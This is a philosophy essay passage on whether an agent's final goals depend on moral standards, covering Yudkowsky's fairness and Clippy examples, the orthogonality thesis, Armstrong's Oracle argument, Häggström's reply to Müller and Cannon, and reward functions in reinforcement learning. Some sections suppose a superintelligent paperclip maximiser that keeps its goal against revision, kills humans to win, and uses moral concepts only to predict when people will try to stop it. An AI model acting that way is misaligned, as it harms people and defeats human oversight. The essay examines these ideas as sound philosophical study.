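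Yudkowsky distinguishes three sources of disagreement about what is fair when three people divide a pie. They may misapply the function they call "fair", for instance by dividing by three incorrectly. They may be wrong about the facts, for instance by thinking there are two pies. Or they may use the word "fair" for different functions, in which case they don't disagree about fairness and just want different things. One of them, Zaire, may know that a third each is fair and still want the whole pie, so his goal would fail a standard that he understands but doesn't care about.

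In Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, Death challenges a young woman to grind the universe to powder and find one atom of justice in it. Yudkowsky agrees that she wouldn't find any. But if one heap has two apples and another has three, the product is six, and nobody would find a six by grinding up the apples. He thinks justice is similarly a logical standard that we compare the world to, not a thing in it.

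Yudkowsky's argument for this adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Most of us would say that killing babies was wrong even if God ordered it, or if someone rewrote a great stone tablet of morality to require it. Yudkowsky concludes that since no change to the physical world could make killing babies right, what is right must be a matter of logic. This assumes that everything is either physical or logical, which a philosopher like Moore would deny.

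If Yudkowsky is right, fairness is independent of agents in one respect, because how it divides the pie doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But many other functions are independent in the same way. Let "zairness" be the function that gives everything to the person whose name comes last in the alphabet. It gives Zaire the whole pie, whatever Yancy believes. Logic alone doesn't favour fairness over zairness as a guide to action. Yudkowsky would say that fairness is better, and that this is also a logical fact, because "better" refers to a function that ranks fairness higher. But Zaire could introduce a word for a function that ranks zairness higher. On Yudkowsky's view, fairness is a standard beyond all agents, as step 5 requires, but its existence doesn't imply that Zaire relies on it when he reaches for the pie.

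Wei Dai, another writer in the same online community, objected to the comparison with logic in a post called *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012). Mathematicians can check a proof, and if their axioms are consistent, they needn't worry that someone will later prove the opposite, but people making moral arguments have no such assurance. A person may find an argument for equal shares convincing, then find an argument for giving more to the hungriest just as convincing, and might have reached a different conclusion if they had heard the two in the opposite order. There may be no single function that people are trying to compute when they argue about what is fair.

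This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's account of justice, although less so in the pie example, from which he has removed almost everything people could argue about. The difficulty does not make Zaire's goal depend on justice, because Zaire would still want the pie if there were no fact about what is fair.

### The paperclip maximiser

Zaire probably has the concept of fairness, even if he ignores it. Yudkowsky's other example is Clippy, an AI that ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. People deciding what to do may ask whether an action is justified, but Clippy never does. Yudkowsky invents the word "clippyflurph" for what Clippy computes instead. There is no justification for turning the universe into paperclips and no clippyflurph for preserving life. He thinks these verdicts don't conflict, just as an answer about length doesn't conflict with an answer about weight.

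On this account, Clippy's goal is arbitrary and terrible, but Clippy is not mistaken about what is right, because it has no opinion on the matter. We can therefore judge an agent's goal by a standard whether or not the agent uses that standard, and the agent could have the goal even if nobody ever judged it.

Someone who accepts the concept reading might answer that clippyflurph is Clippy's concept of good, since it guides Clippy's choices as the concept of good is supposed to guide ours. This answer may save the concept reading, which requires only the concept of good "or one like it", but it leaves step 2 without support. Clippy's measure only counts paperclips, so building a particular factory could be a bad idea by that measure, if another factory would make more paperclips, but maximising paperclips could not be. If a concept is like the concept of good only when an agent's final goal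 could be judged bad by it, Clippy has no such concept.

On the correctness reading, Clippy could still be wrong about its goal. Perhaps its desire presents paperclips as good, as a dog's desire may present poisonous chocolate as good. However, a dog's desires might have evolved to track what is good for it. If engineers designed Clippy only to make paperclips, its ranking has no such function and works exactly as they intended. A defender would have to say that a desire presents its object as good whatever the desire's function or origin, which opponents of the guise of the good deny.

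Clippy is an even harder case for the "worth" reading. If its own body were the last metal in the universe, it would turn itself into paperclips. This would benefit neither Clippy nor anyone else, unless getting what one wants is always a benefit. Bedau could appeal to what Clippy's designers intended, but its goal might have come from a typing error.

All this assumes that Clippy has a goal, which we can't establish just by imagining Clippy. But Clippy predicts the results of its actions, compares plans and looks for another source of steel when the first runs out. It can also fail by overestimating how many paperclips a plan will produce. By the original definition, it acts in order to bring about an outcome. Anyone who says it has only a very complicated tendency to produce paperclips needs a reason that wouldn't also apply to a grass counter who has no concept of worth. Clippy is also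 a clearer example of an agent without the concept of good than Velleman's Satan, who needs that concept in order to reject the good.

### Intelligence and final goals

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, Clippy's goal doesn't show that it is too stupid to be a full agent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal. He excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be less efficient won't stay efficient for long. He also excludes goals that are too complex to use, such as one whose description would take up five planets' worth of material.

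Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency in achieving goals in varied situations. One of his arguments involves an Oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone acted in a certain way. An engineer could connect an Oracle to a more ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary AI would query the Oracle about how many paperclips each possible action would produce, then choose the action that would produce the most. Together, the two would form a superintelligent system that pursued paperclips. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible therefore has to deny that an Oracle is possible, even though any superintelligent agent seems to need the ability to predict the results of actions.

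This argument shows that intelligence by itself does little to constrain what a system pursues. Whether it shows anything about purposes is less clear, because of how Armstrong defines having a goal. He admits that it is difficult to say what has goals, and informally defines an agent as having them if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. This is close to what Nagel called plasticity, which a marble in a bowl also has. Someone who accepts step 1 could grant that a highly intelligent system might reliably fill the world with ice cream and still deny that it has a purpose. The ordinary AI with its Oracle is a better example of a system with a purpose than one that merely meets Armstrong's definition, because it chooses actions for their expected results.

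Some critics think that the right account of agency might exclude purely goal-driven agents, because it would require an agent to decide what to do by considering what it has reason to do. A system that only adjusts the world towards a fixed target would be more like a thermostat. This objection concerns what it takes to have goals. The usual reply is that we can describe how a system designed to pursue a goal would behave without claiming that every agent is like this. A system about to dismantle a city would threaten the residents whether or not it was an agent in the fullest sense.

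That reply is enough to predict what AI systems will do. The philosophical disagreement is much the same as the one about Enoch's shmagent, who may have purposes even if only beings that respond to reasons count as agents.

Another objection is that people have nothing like a goal in the strict sense, if that means a complete ranking of possible outcomes, stated in clear terms and connected to a definite method of making decisions. They have habits, urges and vaguely expressed values, and perhaps nearly all agents produced by evolution are like this. If so, such agents could acquire real goals only through philosophy, by working out what is worth wanting. A standard for goals would then help to produce goals as well as test them.

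This is the most interesting of these objections for step 4, because it gives a standard some part in how an agent comes to have a goal. But its definition of a goal is very strict. A woman who puts the kettle on to make tea has a purpose, even if she hasn't settled how tea ranks against every other outcome. Philosophy might make her goals more precise, but it would have to start from what she already cares about. And Clippy meets the strict definition without doing any philosophy, because its ranking of outcomes came with its program.

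Critics have suggested that intelligence above some level requires philosophical ability, which would lead every agent to the same goal. A good philosopher dislikes arbitrary beliefs, and might come to dislike arbitrary goals such as making paperclips. Armstrong thinks such convergence very unlikely, though he doesn't claim to have ruled it out, because designers who wanted an AI to keep a certain goal would have to fail every time, even if they knew about the danger and tried to prevent it. One can also doubt that disliking arbitrary beliefs leads to disliking arbitrary goals. Arbitrary beliefs are usually false, so they would get in the way of making paperclips, but the arbitrariness of that goal wouldn't make it harder to achieve. Philosophers may be able to show that some ways of choosing goals are confused without there being a best goal, just as mathematicians can reject inconsistent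 sets of axioms without there being a best set.

This objection concerns only whether agents would revise their goals. If Clippy gave up making paperclips after studying philosophy, it would still have had that goal until then.

People sometimes argue for convergence using an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. This preference seems irrational, but greater intelligence might not remove it. The man already knows that the pain will hurt just as much on Tuesday and that the days of the week are a human convention, so if something is wrong with him, it isn't a lack of information or skill. The example suggests that preferences can be unreasonable, as opponents of Hume believe, but also that someone can hold an unreasonable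 preference and act on it.

### Could a superintelligence ignore ethics?

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes Müller and Cannon's argument that the usual case for fearing an AI like Clippy relies on two meanings of "intelligence". *Instrumental intelligence* is the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. *General intelligence* includes every important human cognitive ability, and a superintelligent AI would greatly exceed humans in all of them. Almost any goal may be compatible with instrumental intelligence. But a generally intelligent AI would also be excellent at ethical reasoning, so Müller and Cannon expect it to realise that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips.

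Häggström, a mathematician, argues that a superintelligent AI could think about its final goal but would hardly ever change it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that criterion is the number of paperclips. It therefore favors whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

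There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI capturing the paperclip maximiser and ordering it to care about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maximiser rewrites its final goal because this will result in more paperclips, so it uses the original goal's standard of success to decide to give that goal up.

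The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising AI couldn't use a more fundamental measure of value to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that an AI that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that.

This reply would make any standard for a final goal part of the goal, so that no separate standard remained. Suppose the grass counter would stop if he became convinced that counting was worthless. Häggström could say that the man's final goal was always to do something worthwhile. But the man may never think about what is worthwhile until somebody raises the question, and until then he counts for its own sake. It seems more natural to say that counting is his final goal and that he is open to criticism of it.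 Häggström later admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a superintelligent AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is defending.

Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to win at Go, and ask why it could think that killing all humans would improve its chances but not that killing them would be bad. Häggström answers that it could consider the second thought but would reject it as false, because it would take "negative utility" to mean "fewer wins". This is unconvincing, because a superintelligent AI would surely understand what humans mean by "bad", if only to predict what they will do. His better answer is that the AI could accept that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the amount of pleasure in the world, and not care about either.

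A superintelligent Clippy would therefore have the concept of good after all, and could apply it more accurately than any human. This would satisfy the concept reading as it stands, but it wouldn't support step 1, because Clippy would use the concept to predict when people will try to stop it, not to decide what to pursue. An atheist might similarly use the concept of sacrilege to avoid offending his neighbours.

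Häggström concedes that Clippy might change its goal if three contested claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. It would limit which goals a well-informed superintelligence could keep, but it would not imply that a less intelligent agent, or the same agent before it learned these truths, had no goals. Häggström follows Armstrong's suggestion to picture an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the Tall Order is true, every path may end at the same point, but each has to start from some goal.

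### Rewards and moral standards

Engineers build systems whose success they judge by a standard separate from any moral one. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) use ideas from the philosophy of norms to ask when it makes sense to call such a program's behaviour moral, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*.

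Knoks and Slavkovik first treat the reward function as the program's self-interest. An action is good for the program in a given situation if its reward is positive, and it is right, by this standard, if it belongs to the best policy. An action with a negative reward can still be right, because it may lead to larger rewards later. But morality is a separate domain, in which the same action may be wrong. They think the most natural way to represent morality is with a second reward function.

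Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a version of Pac-Man in which researchers wanted the player not to eat ghosts. The program learned one policy from the game's ordinary points and another from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and a separate algorithm switched between them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the rewards behind the second policy mixed the game's aims with the intended moral penalties. There was therefore no purely moral standard for judging the program's behaviour right or wrong.

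Calling a reward function "ethical" doesn't make it ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an experiment in which a program doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, but it can ask. In one situation baking earns a reward of 1, and in the other killing earns 3. The program learns to ask first and then do whichever earns the reward. They point out that this setup implies that killing three people is sometimes the morally best thing to do.

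The account takes the program's goal as given, so it doesn't cover how something comes to have a goal or whether it would revise one. It describes the reward as the program's self-interest only for illustration. Pac-Man has no obvious interests, and "good for the program" here means whatever its reward function favours. The reward function can show that a policy is bad, but not that the goal it defines is bad.

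If engineers write a separate moral reward function but never give the program the moral rewards, others can use the function as a standard for judging the program's goal, as they can use fairness to judge Zaire's. If engineers instead train the program to maximise both the moral rewards and its original ones, the moral rewards become part of its goal. The program may then behave much better, but nothing in its training tests whether the combined goal is worth pursuing, just as nothing in Clippy's program tests whether paperclips are worth making.
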